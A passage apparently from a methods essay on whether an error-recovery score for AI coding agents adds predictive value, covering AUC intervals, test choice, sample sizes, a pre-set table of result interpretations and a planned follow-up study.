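The team now unseals the records of which jobs needed a later fix. It fits one formula using the rival measures and another that also uses the recovery score, then tests both on agents left out of the fitting. Including the recovery score raises the AUC from 0.78 to 0.80, an added value of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.045. The score might add nothing, or it might add more than four times the smallest gain the team considers worth having.

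The interval has to treat each agent as one case, because all of an agent's jobs share the same recovery score. Counting every job separately would make the result look far more certain than it is. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives an example in which researchers measure ten patients twice. Wrongly treating the 20 measurements as independent lowers the correlation needed for significance from 0.63 to 0.44.

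The interval should also include the uncertainty from fitting the formulas. Yan and colleagues' largest judge added 0.020 beyond simple counts, but the interval just included zero because they refitted the formulas for every resample. With the fitted predictions held fixed, the interval ran from 0.002 to 0.038. A team could therefore turn an unclear result into a clear one by choosing how to compute the interval after seeing the results.

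Statisticians disagree about which test to use. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* argues that researchers should choose a single test, because requiring two to be significant makes real improvements harder to detect. It recommends testing whether the new measure's regression coefficient is non-zero, and says that tests comparing the AUCs of nested formulas are invalid. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, reply that comparing AUCs is sound if both formulas are fixed and tested on independent data.

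The gain in AUC seems the better choice for the recovery score because it shows how much the score improves predictions for new agents. A non-zero coefficient shows only that the score adds some information, and even a duplicate of an existing measure can appear to do that when the existing measures are noisy.

An unclear result is unsurprising with 40 agents. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues simulated a new blood marker that raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.86. Their test detected this improvement about 52% of the time with 90 patients and 85% of the time with 180. The improvement was easier to detect because the new marker was unrelated to the existing ones.

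If the true gain is 0.02 and the interval narrows with the square root of the number of agents, the team would need about 130 agents for an 80% chance of an interval entirely above zero. They would need about 510 for the same chance of an interval entirely above 0.01. Extra jobs from the same 40 agents would help much less, because they would add no new recovery scores. Calculating a recovery score for each job would help more, but a score based on one or two errors would be very noisy.

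### The verdict

The recovery score carries some signal, since it orders agents with equal task success better than chance. The team has not shown that the score outperforms the combined rival or improves predictions of later fixes, so the result is undecided.

The team should settle what each result would mean before running the test. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of the software around a language model, fixed the status of every possible result while the test data were still sealed. However, its authors already knew the results of two earlier studies and acknowledge that they weren't blind to the pattern they expected. For the recovery score, the table could look like this.

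| Result | Matched pairs | Added AUC | Claim the team may make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | The test shows an advantage over the rival of less than 10 points | Whole interval below 0.01 | With these rivals available, the score adds nothing that matters for this use |
| Distinct but not shown useful | The score beats both chance and the rival | Interval not entirely above 0.01 | The score captures differences in recovery that the rivals miss |
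| Distinct and useful | The score beats both chance and the rival | Whole interval above 0.01 | The score also improves predictions of later fixes, by the amount stated |
| Undecided | Any other result | Any other result | The team may report the estimates and their intervals, but not claim that the score is redundant or better than the rival |

In the table, a gain in AUC without an advantage on the pairs counts as undecided, because the new score could be a second noisy measurement of something the rivals already measure. Showing that the score is redundant also takes a lot of data. If the two scores are equally good and disagree as often as they do here, the team would need about 260 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that any advantage is below 10 points. For a near-duplicate that differed from the rival on only a tenth of the pairs, the team would need about 60.

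The next study should be the larger paired comparison, with annotators judging 20 new pairs on which the recovery score and the rival disagree. If the annotators agree with the recovery score on at least 15 of them, and the score again beats chance across all the matched pairs, the verdict changes to "distinct but not shown useful". An even split would leave the verdict undecided, though the team would then have little reason to spend more on the score.

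That study should also address a weakness in the first 12 pairs: one agent may repair more errors because it makes easier ones. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) restarted agents from their own recorded failures, without warning them that anything was wrong, and allowed up to 100 further steps. The team could adapt this by starting both agents in a pair from the same recorded failures. Agents may find inherited errors easier or harder to notice than their own, so the team should use this as an additional check and keep the annotators' judgements of ordinary logs as the main evidence.

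To show that recovery is useful as well as distinct, the team would need a larger study of later fixes, ideally with several hundred agents. If it can't find that many, it could calculate recovery separately for each software project an agent works on. This would give several scores per agent, each based on enough errors to be reasonably reliable, although scores from the same agent would still be related.
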